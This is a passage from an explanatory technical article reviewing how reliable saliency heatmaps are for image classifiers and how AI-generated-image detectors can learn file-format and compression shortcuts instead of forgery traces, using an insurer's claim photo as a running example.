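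Grad-CAM passed on the fourth network, DenseNet-201, but only when the feature maps came from the last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels are active for a typical class. It failed on this network too when the maps came from the normalisation layer just before the final averaging. A user could therefore get distinct or near-identical maps from the same network, depending on a setting that most heatmap reports would not mention.

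*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) describes an earlier test that compares the maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes. That test is much easier to pass. A grosbeak and a fire engine share few features, so a method could give those two different maps and still give the grosbeak and the Grandala the same map.

CASE, the method Williamson and colleagues propose, removes whatever the target class's slopes have in common with the average slopes of the three classes the network most often confuses with it. In the grosbeak example, with the Grandala as the only rival, this amounts to choosing γ = 1.04, which gives the wing 0.79 and puts the body just below zero. CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks. But masking its brightest pixels didn't generally lower the network's confidence more than masking Grad-CAM's, and on the network VGG-19 two other methods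 produced significantly larger drops. Williamson and colleagues explain that removing a feature several classes share can lower confidence more than removing the one that tells them apart. A map that finds distinguishing features well may therefore score worse on this masking test.

These tests can show that two maps differ, but not whether either is right. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built a dataset in which the right answer is known. They designed cartoon beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings that combine in 2,592 ways, and chose 50 of the combinations as species. Because a computer draws the birds, it can redraw any picture without the beak and leave no grey patch. The training pictures included birds with missing parts, so a picture like this is not unusual for the network.

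One of their tests uses a bird and two wrong species that each share a different pair of parts with it. If one shares its beak and wings and the other its feet and tail, the first species' map should put more weight on the beak and wings than the second's, and less on the feet and tail. Guessing would score about 0.5. Grad-CAM scored 0.93 on the network VGG16, 0.78 on ResNet-50 and 0.48 on a transformer, while integrated gradients scored at least 0.91 on all three. So maps for wrong classes are not always poor, although this test is easier than the grosbeak case because the two species share different parts with the bird.

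The maps often picked out relevant parts but did not reliably rank them by importance. Hesse and colleagues removed one part at a time and compared the drop in the logit with the importance the map assigned to that part. The rank correlation was only about 0.1 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and about 0.2 for integrated gradients. No method they examined did well on this measure.

Asking a contrastive question doesn't guarantee a sensible answer either. Hesse and colleagues also tested counterfactual visual explanations, a method that looks for patches to swap between two pictures until the network changes its classification. Even when the pictures showed two birds in the same pose that differed in a single part, the method proposed an average of 1.65 swaps between places that weren't on the same body part.

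### When the network does not use the field mark

Rong and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 25 people with no special knowledge of birds. Each person saw examples of two similar species, then had three seconds to look at a new photograph before choosing which species it showed. In one photograph, people looked mostly at the white feathers on a black wing, but the network's maps were brightest on the yellow head. Those maps could still be correct, if the network didn't use the wing.

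Rong and colleagues tested which regions held more information by keeping only 5% of the pixels in each picture and training new networks on what was left. Accuracy was 81% with the pixels that people had looked at and about 70% with those that the maps ranked highest, so people had found the more informative regions. But, as with the retrained fingerprint networks, this doesn't show what the original network used. If the original relied on the yellow head, the map was faithful and the classifier did not use more informative features.

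The comparison also favours the people, because their task was to tell two species apart, while the maps explained one score out of 200. This difference may account for some of the gap between 81% and 70%, and contrastive maps would have made for a fairer comparison.

### Is a forgery like a similar species?

In *Multi-attentional Deepfake Detection* (2021), Zhao, Zhou and colleagues applied this idea to deepfakes, pictures and videos in which software has replaced or altered a face. They argue that real and fake faces now differ only in subtle, local ways, like two similar birds with different beaks, and they treat detection as fine-grained classification with two categories. Their detector uses several attention maps to gather evidence from different parts of the face, and takes texture from the network's early layers because faint artefacts can disappear in later ones. *Detection of Deepfake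 Videos Using Long Distance Attention* (2021) makes the same comparison, and *Deepfake Detection with Spatio-Temporal Consistency and Attention* (2025) still uses it for video.

The comparison makes sense as a guide to designing detectors for faces. It fits less well where the trace covers the whole frame, as a generator's ripple can, because there is no local detail, such as a beak, to find.

The comparison is also a poor guide to repairing heatmaps. Suppose a detector has separate logits for "fake" and "real", z_f and z_r. Its probability for "fake" is:

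p = e^(z_f) / (e^(z_f) + e^(z_r)) = 1/(1 + e^(−(z_f − z_r)))

The insurer's detector applies this formula to its single logit z, which takes the place of z_f − z_r and so is already a contrast between the two classes. If the two-output detector had weights of 2.0 and 2.0 for one trace and 1.0 and 0.2 for another, an equivalent detector with one output would use the differences, 0 and 0.8, as its weights. Plain Grad-CAM on that output gives the same map as Finer-CAM with γ = 1.

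Finer-CAM doesn't change the pattern of the map when the only classes are "fake" and "real". If the score for "fake" is z, we can write the score for "real" as −z. Subtracting γ times the "real" score then gives z − γ(−z) = (1 + γ)z, which only makes the map brighter. So if the map of the car door is misleading, the reason is not evidence that "fake" and "real" share.

The overlap test of Williamson and colleagues is also of little use for a detector with a single logit, z. The map for "fake" keeps the cells that raise z, and the map for "real" keeps those that lower it, so the two can hardly overlap. The detector would pass the test easily even if both maps were wrong.

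Contrastive maps could still help with other forensic classifiers. A network that identifies which generator made a picture has many classes, and two versions of one generator may leave almost the same traces. With a detector that reports separate scores for "real" and "fake", an examiner should use a map of the difference between the two scores, not of the "fake" score alone.

A second problem, which is harder to fix, is that researchers have a list of the true differences between bird species but no such list for forgeries. Zhang and colleagues used CUB's attributes to find the three traits that best separate two species, had CLIP highlight each trait from its name, and compared the results with the classifier's map. In one example, the classifier's map matched only one of the three traits, the crest.

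Even for birds, a list of distinguishing features can be incomplete. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, describe the Blue Grosbeak and the Indigo Bunting, both in CUB, as visually identical except for beak size, and train networks to concentrate on the beak. But the male grosbeak also has chestnut wing bars, which the bunting lacks, as a field guide can show. If a network used those bars, someone checking its map against the beak would mark it as wrong, even though the difference is real.

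Guides exist for the visible errors in AI-generated pictures, such as badly drawn hands, but no guide lists the invisible traces that separate real pictures from fake ones. Researchers have identified some, such as ripples and noise patterns, but others remain unknown. If the insurer's map highlights the dent and misses a trace in the sky, the claims handler has no list of traces to check the sky against.

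## Do the maps describe the network they are supposed to explain?

Anyone with access to the detector can test whether the map of the car door depends on it, even though the claims handler can't compare the map with a list of true traces. The least demanding test is to ruin the network and see whether the map changes. A more demanding test is to delete the pixels that the map highlights and see how far the detector's score falls.

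### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested maps on two kinds of altered network. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the final layer and working down until no trained weights were left. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large object recogniser, and after each step they made a new map of the same photograph and compared it with the original map. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network on them. Networks trained this way memorised the shuffled labels for over 95% of their training pictures, but could only guess on new ones. A map of such a network can't show a real connection between pictures and labels, because the network never learned one.

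The plain gradient map and Grad-CAM changed both when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network's layers and when they trained it on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the layers, gave practically the same map however many layers they scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM map, also barely changed under scrambling. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

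Integrated gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of scrambling the network, and the ranking of the pixels stayed close to the original when the comparison ignored whether each pixel's share was positive or negative. When the signs were included, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A person looking at the map would probably have missed this large change.

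Part of the reason is that integrated gradients often come close to multiplying each pixel's value by its slope. If the slopes are random, the product is the photograph with speckle over it, and the bird still shows. Edges appear for another reason. Adebayo and colleagues found that, in a tiny network with a single 3 × 3 filter, the slope varies across the picture only with the pattern of active filter positions around each pixel. That pattern is the same across an even surface, so the slopes there are equal, but it changes at an edge whatever numbers the filter contains.

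An ordinary edge detector, which has no access to any network, produces pictures much like these maps. The dent in the car door has many edges, so a map could outline it and look convincing to the claims handler even if the network had learned nothing about fakes.

### When should the map have changed?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the maps for a trained and an untrained network can be similar and still be correct. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so the correct map may highlight the digit whether or not the network is trained. They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, they joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object that belonged to a particular group of classes, here the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted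 both photographs on an untrained network but only the espresso on the trained one. It also passed when the task was to spot digits with the lower half missing. Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye, but they had built the pictures so that the right answer was obvious.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a flaw in how the checks compare maps. The checks often use structural similarity (SSIM), which is close to zero for statistically unrelated maps. A method that returned new random noise every time would therefore pass with an excellent score. Gradient maps are speckled, which may explain some of their success on these checks.

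Scrambling from the top also leaves the lower layers intact at first. If those layers don't respond to a smooth patch of lake, no later layer can respond to it either, whether or not that later layer has been scrambled, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after scrambling. Binder and colleagues scrambled a layer of ResNet-34, a network with connections that carry signals past each block of layers, and found that the 1,000 logits still correlated with the original ones. The network had therefore changed less than is assumed in the test. They also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP, which change little under scrambling, predicted the effect of replacing parts of the picture with blurred patches substantially better than gradients and integrated gradients did.

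Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, interprets a failed check as a result about one combination of method, network and task. It doesn't prove that the method ignores a network's weights in general, but the insurer doesn't need to settle that. If the map of the car door stays the same after someone scrambles every layer of the detector, including the lowest, the map contains no evidence of what the detector learned in training, whether the cause is the method or the photograph.

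Judging whether a map has changed enough after the network is scrambled requires reference points for similarity. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, a veterinary study, uses two. The ceiling is the agreement between maps from two halves of a set of 25 trained final layers, and the floor is the agreement between maps of two different animals with the same disease. If a map's agreement with the original stays near the ceiling after scrambling, the map is not responding to the network. The floor is needed because two maps can resemble each other simply because both are bright in the middle.

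In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) tried to fix the maps by comparing values across classes. Their method multiplies slope by pixel value for every class. It keeps a positive value in a class's map only if no other class has a higher one at that pixel, and a negative value only if no other class has a lower one. When the weights are random, each of 1,000 classes is equally likely to have the highest or lowest value at a pixel, so about 999 in 1,000 pixels in a map go blank. The method passes the checks on object recognisers, but it leaves the map for the insurer's detector unchanged. That detector's scores for "fake" and "real" are exact opposites, so every positive value for "fake" is the higher of the two, every negative value is the lower, and all of them are kept.

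### Deleting the highlighted pixels

A map can depend on the network and still be wrong about which pixels matter. In a deletion test, software removes pixels in the order of importance that the map gives them, and records the classifier's output after each step. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, describe the usual summary, an average drop:

score = [1/(L + 1)] × [(f₀ − f₁) + (f₀ − f₂) + … + (f₀ − f_L)]

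Here f₀ is the probability for the intact picture, f₁ the probability after one step, and L the number of steps. Suppose the car door's probability of being fake falls from 0.97 to 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20 in three steps. The drops from 0.97 are 0.17, 0.47 and 0.77, which gives a score of 1.41/4, or about 0.35. If the probability falls to 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 with another map, the score is about 0.22. The probability ends at 0.20 with both maps, but the higher-scoring map ranks the influential pixels earlier.

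A network trained on intact photographs may fail on photographs full of holes because the holes are unfamiliar, rather than because useful information is missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A ResNet-50 that recognised 76.68% of intact photographs got 0.5% of the damaged ones right. The same kind of network, trained from scratch on damaged photographs, got 63.53% of them right. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar holes.

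A deletion test that skips retraining can therefore give a worthless map a good score. Hooker and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 numbers were related to the label. They removed the 12 useless numbers first, which is the worst possible order, and accuracy still fell quickly. When they retrained the model, accuracy didn't fall until they started removing the useful numbers.

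### Retraining, and what it measures

Their remedy is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). The researcher makes a map for every training and test picture, paints over the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels that the map ranks highest, and trains a new network on the result. The better the maps, the less accurate the new network should be. Hooker and colleagues did this for 18 kinds of map on three photo collections (everyday objects, food and birds) and trained five networks for each setting.

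Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than an edge detector or random maps, and usually did worse than the random maps. Ordinary SmoothGrad also failed to beat random maps, but two of its variants did far better than random on all three collections. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar split on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. Removing the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest soon lowered accuracy, but with integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP, accuracy held until 70% of the pixels were gone.

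This is the best evidence for the maps, because it shows that some methods can find informative parts of an object photograph. The same CIFAR-10 experiment also gives a reason for doubt, because another successful method scored slightly below Grad-CAM but caught up when the researchers just smoothed its maps.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, followed this up on the CUB bird photographs, using two kinds of map that don't depend on any network. One removes scattered random pixels, and the other removes a single randomly placed rectangle. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks, and lower accuracy counts as a better map.

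| Share of pixels removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle scores far better on ROAR, although both choices are blind. A network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but it can't reconstruct a head that is completely missing.

Song and colleagues then took maps from existing methods and blurred them slightly. Blurring can't add information about the network, because it uses only the finished map. Yet blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads out the bright spots improved it in 74. With ROAD, a later variant designed to remove some of ROAR's biases, the counts were 78 and 76. Across methods, map smoothness predicted most of the differences in ROAR accuracy.

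The success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared is therefore harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues found that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the picture. Some of their advantage over scattered random pixels may come from the shape of the removed regions. A random map of equal smoothness would be a fairer control. Song and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of smoothness with every ROAR score.

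Retraining also means that the test measures the accuracy of a new network, which may use cues that the original ignored. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper about baselines for attribution, concludes that ROAR gives more information about the key features of the dataset than about a particular network. Hooker and colleagues themselves warn that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is removed. This would be a serious problem for the insurer, because a ripple that covers the whole frame has a copy in every patch. A retrained detector would probably find it in whatever pixels were left, so good and bad maps would get nearly the same score.

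### Do the tests agree with each other?

ROAR can rate a method over a whole collection but can't rate a single map, and the claims handler has only one map, of one car door. Tomsett and colleagues asked whether the tests that need no retraining are consistent enough to rate single maps. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, using one network with 86% accuracy.

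The ranking of the methods depended on the colour that replaced the removed pixels. With the average colour, the best method was the one that multiplies slope by pixel value. With random colours, SHAP came first. Another test reversed the order and removed the least important pixels first, which should leave the score high if the map is good. In that test, the edge detector was among the best methods and slope times pixel value came last. An edge detector ranks large areas of even colour as unimportant, and replacing them with another even colour removes little that an object recogniser uses. The same replacement would erase the sensor noise in a clear sky, and a forensic classifier may well rely on that noise.

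The rankings of the methods also changed from photograph to photograph. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when every photograph gives the same ranking and 0 when the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. A method that does well on average may therefore still do badly on the next photograph. Tomsett and colleagues stress that one network and one dataset can only illustrate the problem, and they advise users to repeat the checks on their own classifier.

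Such a study can test only consistency, because nobody knows the correct maps for ordinary photographs. Experiments with built-in answers, like the espresso pairs or the cartoon birds of Hesse and colleagues, can also test correctness. *Ground truth based comparison of saliency maps algorithms* (Szczepankiewicz, Popowicz and colleagues, 2023) presents such a benchmark for three network designs, because it was still unclear which techniques are the most accurate. Chaszczewicz cautions that a method that recovers the answer in constructed data may not do so in the data someone cares about. An espresso next to a baboon is much easier to locate than a ripple spread across a car door.

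### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that better tests can't remove. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it gives the features add up to the difference between the score for the picture and the average score for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's share depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, and many people prefer them for that reason.

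A detector that measures a single trace is enough to show the problem. The trace's strength ranges from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the questioned picture. The detector's score changes linearly between the values in the table.

| Detector | Score at 0 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 1 | Share of the trace | Effect of weakening the trace slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Score falls |
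| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | Score rises |

Completeness forces the trace's share to equal the score at 1 minus the score at 0, so the share is the same for all three detectors. The user can't tell from it whether weakening the trace would lower the score, raise it or leave it unchanged. Detectors that behave the same near the questioned picture can also give the trace different shares. A fourth detector that always returns 1 behaves exactly like B there, but its trace gets a share of 0.

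The theorem extends this to networks with many features. It assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black picture normally does. It also assumes that the family of possible networks includes simple functions made of straight pieces, like those in the table, which is true of ordinary neural networks of reasonable size. Suppose an examiner uses some rule to decide from the shares whether a detector responds to small changes in a feature. The rule has one worst-case success rate on detectors that do respond and another on those that don't. For a complete and linear method, these two rates can't add up to more than 1, which is the total for a coin toss (0.5 + 0.5).

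This result concerns guarantees, and real training might never produce the cases that break them, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution had predicted the effect. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data such as credit applications, but all the methods were close to guessing on three image collections. The image result is limited as evidence against heatmaps because each feature was a single pixel, while people who read heatmaps look at regions.

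The theorem leaves several things possible. If the score is a plain weighted sum, all the usual methods recover its behaviour. Gradients are reliable for small enough changes. Occlusion and RISE are not complete in this sense, so the theorem doesn't condemn them, although nobody has proved when they work either. And a user can always ask the network directly, by changing the feature and reading the new score. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how often n random queries will catch a network that responds to one feature:

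chance of detection = 1 − [1 − 2ε/(Lδ)]ⁿ

Here δ is the size of the change the user allows, ε is the smallest effect worth finding, and L is a limit on how steeply the score can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching about 20,000 for ten pixels. Nobody could search a whole photograph this way, but someone who already suspects one particular property can test it with few queries.

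*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (placing every pair of features in order) at once. The four-line proof, which has been checked by computer, assumes only that equally good networks can rely on different features. If ripples and JPEG seams nearly always occur together in the training fakes, one training run may produce a detector that relies more on ripples, and another may produce one that relies more on seams. A ranking that puts the two features in order can't be right about both detectors unless it changes between them. An examiner could therefore get a different explanation after a routine update that left the detector's accuracy the same.

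*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring each feature separately can fail even for very simple functions if a group of features is correlated. It also proves that a single score for the whole group can succeed. For the car door, that would mean reporting one joint effect for the ripple and the seams instead of dividing it between them, which requires knowing beforehand that the two belong together.

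### When someone gains from a misleading map

In 2017, research groups led by Amirata Ghorbani and Pieter-Jan Kindermans showed that people can also manipulate attribution maps deliberately. In some cases the manipulation doesn't change the classifier's decision, so an unchanged decision doesn't rule out tampering with the map.

Chaszczewicz describes a similar dispute about attention weights. In 2019, Jain and Wallace studied software that answers questions about short texts. They found alternative attention weights that highlighted irrelevant words but left the answers almost the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that changing the weights separately for each example doesn't show that a complete working model could behave this way. When they trained complete models to produce such weights, the weights were less extreme and contained less useful information. They still concluded that attention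 weights are not the one true account of how a model reaches its output.

People can benefit from a false map in an insurance claim, which is rarely true in a laboratory. A claimant who can't stop the detector from classifying a photograph as fake may only need to make the map highlight something harmless, such as a reflection, so that the claims handler dismisses the verdict as a false alarm. A company that sells detectors can also benefit, because a map centred on the damage looks more reassuring than one centred on signs of compression. False maps are harder to detect because, by a theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, two networks can behave identically around a photograph and still have different maps.

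The insurer can partly guard against a dishonest supplier by recomputing the map from the original file with independent software. That doesn't help if the claimant tampered with the photograph before uploading it, because the independent software will compute the same misleading map.

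## Are forensic detectors recognising forgery or the history of the file?

Even a perfectly faithful map of the car door would mislead the claims handler if the detector had learned to respond to how the file was saved. Many collections of training images make this easy to learn. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) compares six well-known collections. In all six, most of the real photographs had gone through JPEG compression, while the generated images were PNG files, a format that keeps every pixel exactly. The insurer's detector was trained on one of these collections.

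### JPEG photographs and PNG fakes

A network trained on such data can do well by treating compression marks as a sign of a real photograph. In the earlier insurer example, the training fakes were the JPEGs, so the shortcut was the reverse. Because the insurer's web form saves every upload as a JPEG, a detector trained on data with the common mismatch would be more likely to pass forged claims as real.

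Grommelt and colleagues tested whether networks take this shortcut. They trained ResNet-50 detectors on GenImage, which combines ImageNet photographs, mostly JPEGs of quality 96, with uncompressed pictures from eight generators. Even light JPEG compression made the detectors classify many more of the fakes as real. This could have happened because compression also weakens generation traces, so they repeated the test on real photographs of faces stored as PNG files, which have no such traces. A detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney classified 80.45% of these photographs correctly. Compressing them raised the figure to 94.84% at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60, which shows that the detector was using compression itself as evidence that a picture was real.

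Picture size was a second shortcut. Each generator in GenImage produces pictures of one fixed size, while the photographs vary in size. A detector trained on 128 × 128 pixel pictures from the generator BigGAN classified most photographs correctly, but made more mistakes on photographs close to that size.

Grommelt and colleagues then retrained their detectors on photographs of quality 96 and fakes compressed to the same quality, with similar sizes and subjects in both classes. Average accuracy across generators rose from 71.68% to 82.74%, although the new training set was less than a quarter as large. In one case, accuracy fell by about 7 points, when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion were tested on images from Wukong. Both generators produce images of the same size, which had raised the earlier score.

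Wang and colleagues, who built the insurer's detector, had tried to make it less sensitive to compression by compressing random training images of both classes. This helps but doesn't remove the mismatch, because photographs that were already JPEGs are then compressed twice and the fakes only once, and double compression leaves its own marks.

### A near-perfect score on marketplace photographs

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts to remove one such shortcut. The task resembles the insurer's, but the generated pictures are among the photographs that customers attach to marketplace reviews, which can support a refund claim. Of the 186,527 images collected, the 169,751 real ones were WebP files because the hosting service had converted them to that format, which discards fine detail much as JPEG does. The 16,776 fakes came from ten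 generators and were JPEGs. No product appeared in both the training and test sets, so the detector couldn't succeed by remembering products.

The detector combined a large pretrained image network with 44 hand-designed measurements of an image's spectrum and noise. Kuturin and colleagues left the pretrained network unchanged and trained only a small network on top. They scored the detector by PR-AUC, which combines precision (the share of images classified as fake that are fake) and recall (the share of fakes that the detector catches). A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.09, the share of fakes in the test set.

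Kuturin and colleagues' detector scored 0.9999, but its score fell to 0.7254 when they converted the test fakes to WebP, the format of the real photographs. To check whether the conversion had destroyed the evidence of forgery, they ran the same files through five public detectors, whose scores rose or fell by at most 0.07. This control is weaker than it looks, because those detectors scored only 0.10 to 0.30 before the conversion and so had little room to fall. Another version of the team's own detector, built on a different pretrained network, provides a better control. Its score fell by only 0.032, so enough evidence had survived the conversion for that version to detect it.

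The researchers tried to fix this by converting the training fakes to WebP as well. The retrained detector scored 0.9976 on converted test files, but it gave fakes in their original format a median probability of 0.0004 of being fake and caught only 24.7% of them. Only the fakes had passed through the researchers' own converter, so the detector had learned to recognise the converter's output. In a hand check of a few dozen files, it classified everything that had gone through the converter as fake, including real photographs.

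For the second repair, Kuturin and colleagues put both classes through the same final step, resizing each image to 1,200 pixels on its long side and saving it as a WebP of quality 80. They also dropped the 44 measurements, which respond strongly to compression. The median probability for untouched fakes rose from 0.0004 to 0.9999. To find out which change had worked, they then trained every combination three times. The table gives the average PR-AUC on files in their original formats.

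| Detector | Only the fakes re-encoded | Both classes re-encoded |
|---|---|---|
| With the 44 measurements | 0.680 | 0.892 |
| Without them | 0.716 | 0.857 |

Giving both classes the same final encoding added 0.176 on average. Dropping the measurements brought no average gain, because it helped when the classes had different final encodings but hurt when they had the same one. Kuturin and colleagues therefore restored the measurements in their final detector, which scored 0.892.

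The test behind these scores still has real photographs in one format and fakes in another, the same difference that produced the 0.9999. Kuturin and colleagues use this test because a marketplace would receive such a mixture. They checked the detector's dependence on format separately, by giving 1,500 real and 1,500 fake images eight encoding histories, from a single WebP conversion to JPEG at quality 50. For the median image, the probability moved by 0.0001, but 33.0% of the images crossed the decision threshold under at least one history, compared with 59.0% after the first repair. 59.1% of the fakes crossed, against about 7% of the real photographs. A forger could therefore often change the verdict by saving the file differently.

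### Bias and lost evidence

A detector's verdict may change after compression because the compression erased the evidence, so the change doesn't prove that the detector relies on compression. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), repeated social media compression of video removes the fine patterns that the detector WaveRep relies on, and WaveRep's performance drops to chance within five rounds. Ricker and colleagues call this a lack of robustness. They use "bias" for a different fault, in which a detector learns to associate the processing with one class because of a mismatch in the training data.

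Their framework, BIAS-ID, separates the two by looking at scores instead of accuracy. C(x) is the probability of "fake" that a detector gives to image x, and T_l is a transformation at level l, such as JPEG compression at quality 80. The score shift is:

Δ_l(x) = C(T_l(x)) − C(x)

If saving the car door at quality 80 lowers its score from 0.97 to 0.60, the shift is −0.37. Ricker and colleagues average the shifts over a set of real images and a set of fakes. Where compression only erases evidence, they expect both sets to drift towards 0.5, so that the fakes go down, the real images go up and the two averages roughly cancel. In a biased detector they don't cancel. The aggregated transformation sensitivity (ATS) takes the size of what remains at each level and averages it over all levels in the set L:

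ATS = (1/|L|) × Σ_l |mean Δ_l(real) + mean Δ_l(fake)|

It runs from 0 to 2. To show that it works, Ricker and colleagues trained three detectors on the same 800 photographs and 800 matching fakes and changed only the compression.

| Training images | Mean shift, real | Mean shift, fake | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random compression of both classes | +0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Real compressed, fake uncompressed | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
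| Real uncompressed, fake compressed | +0.624 | +0.252 | 0.876 |

An ordinary robustness test compresses all the test images equally and reports the accuracy, which is similar for the two biased detectors. But if the insurer used them on its uploads, which its form always compresses, one would let forgeries through and the other would flag honest claimants' images as forged.

A high ATS can also arise without any mismatch in training. Suppose a detector responds only to a generator's ripple and gives a score of 0.02 to any picture without one. Compression that erases the ripple would lower the scores of fakes from 0.98 to 0.02 and leave those of real photographs unchanged, so the shifts would add up to −0.96. The separate figure for real photographs helps distinguish the two causes. If compression makes a detector rate real photographs as much more "real", the loss of a generation trace can't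 be the reason, because those photographs never had one.

Ricker and colleagues applied the framework to six published detectors, using 1,000 photographs from uncompressed originals and fakes with matching content. These are the results for JPEG compression:

| Detector | Mean shift, real | Mean shift, fake | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | +0.045 | −0.093 | 0.075 |
| RINE | +0.149 | −0.148 | 0.150 |
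| UnivFD | +0.063 | −0.073 | 0.151 |
| DRCT | +0.218 | −0.065 | 0.184 |
| SPAI | +0.099 | −0.222 | 0.275 |
| AIDE | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |

RINE's two averages almost cancel, but its ATS is 0.150 because the imbalance changes direction between quality levels.

AIDE behaves like the demonstration detector that learned from compressed photographs and uncompressed fakes. Its training data paired ImageNet photographs with Stable Diffusion pictures, the combination that Grommelt and colleagues found to be mismatched in GenImage, so a format shortcut is a likely cause. Ricker and colleagues suggest that AIDE may instead rely on frequency information, which JPEG alters. When they compressed the test images, AIDE's accuracy rose. It had given the uncompressed real photographs a mean score of 0.64, on the "fake" side of the threshold, and compression moved many of them to the "real" side. Judged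 by accuracy alone, AIDE would have seemed to cope well with compression.

Each of the six detectors showed bias under at least one of the transformations, which included WebP compression, resizing, rotation and conversion to grayscale. SPAI's mean score for fake images was 0.87 in colour and almost 0 in grayscale.

### When the test images are mismatched

Some detectors aren't trained on labelled images, so they can't learn a format shortcut from them. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) found that a mismatched test set can still distort these detectors' results. One audited detector rebuilds each picture with part of an image generator and measures how much the picture changes, on the assumption that generated pictures change less. Zhou and Wang measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a random fake gets a more fake-like score than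 a random real photograph, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

On GenImage pictures, the AUC of one version of the detector rose from 0.740 to 0.762 under heavy JPEG compression. The real photographs were already JPEGs, so further compression affected them less than the fakes. When Zhou and Wang saved every picture as a JPEG of quality 95 before the test, the rise shrank from 0.022 to 0.011, and nearly all of the remaining rise came from BigGAN's pictures. The AUC without heavy compression hardly changed. The difference in compression history had therefore distorted the evidence about robustness much more than the basic result.

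Such mismatches still go unnoticed. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 2,000 faces, half of them generated, and the best had an AUC of 0.9961. After a reviewer's question, they inspected how the files were encoded. In the 250 files they checked from each class, all the real faces used one table of JPEG rounding steps and all the generated faces used another. A program could have separated the classes from the file headers alone, and Singh and colleagues can't tell how much of the 0.9961 depends on this difference. No detector did measurably better than chance on 80 screenshots. The detectors may have lost a compression cue, or they may have been unable to handle an unfamiliar kind of picture. Re-encoding all the faces identically would help to decide between these explanations, but Singh and colleagues had not yet done so.

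A network may not use a mismatch between the real and generated files it learns from. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which several networks learned from real videos compressed with one codec and generated videos compressed with another. Their accuracy was almost the same as when all the videos shared a codec, and only one network showed a noticeable effect. The difference between two video codecs may be harder to learn than the difference between compressed and uncompressed pictures. Inspecting the training files can only raise a suspicion, and confirming it requires testing the detector.

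### Why a heatmap would not have exposed the fault

The marketplace detector scored 0.9999 largely by recognising file formats. Kuturin and colleagues describe an explanation of a shortcut-driven decision as "a faithful map of the wrong cause". A heatmap of this detector could have looked as reasonable as the one of the dented car door, and it could even have passed a deletion test. If the heatmap highlighted a product's label, blurring the label would remove both the format's marks and any generation trace, so the score could fall whichever of the two the detector relied on.

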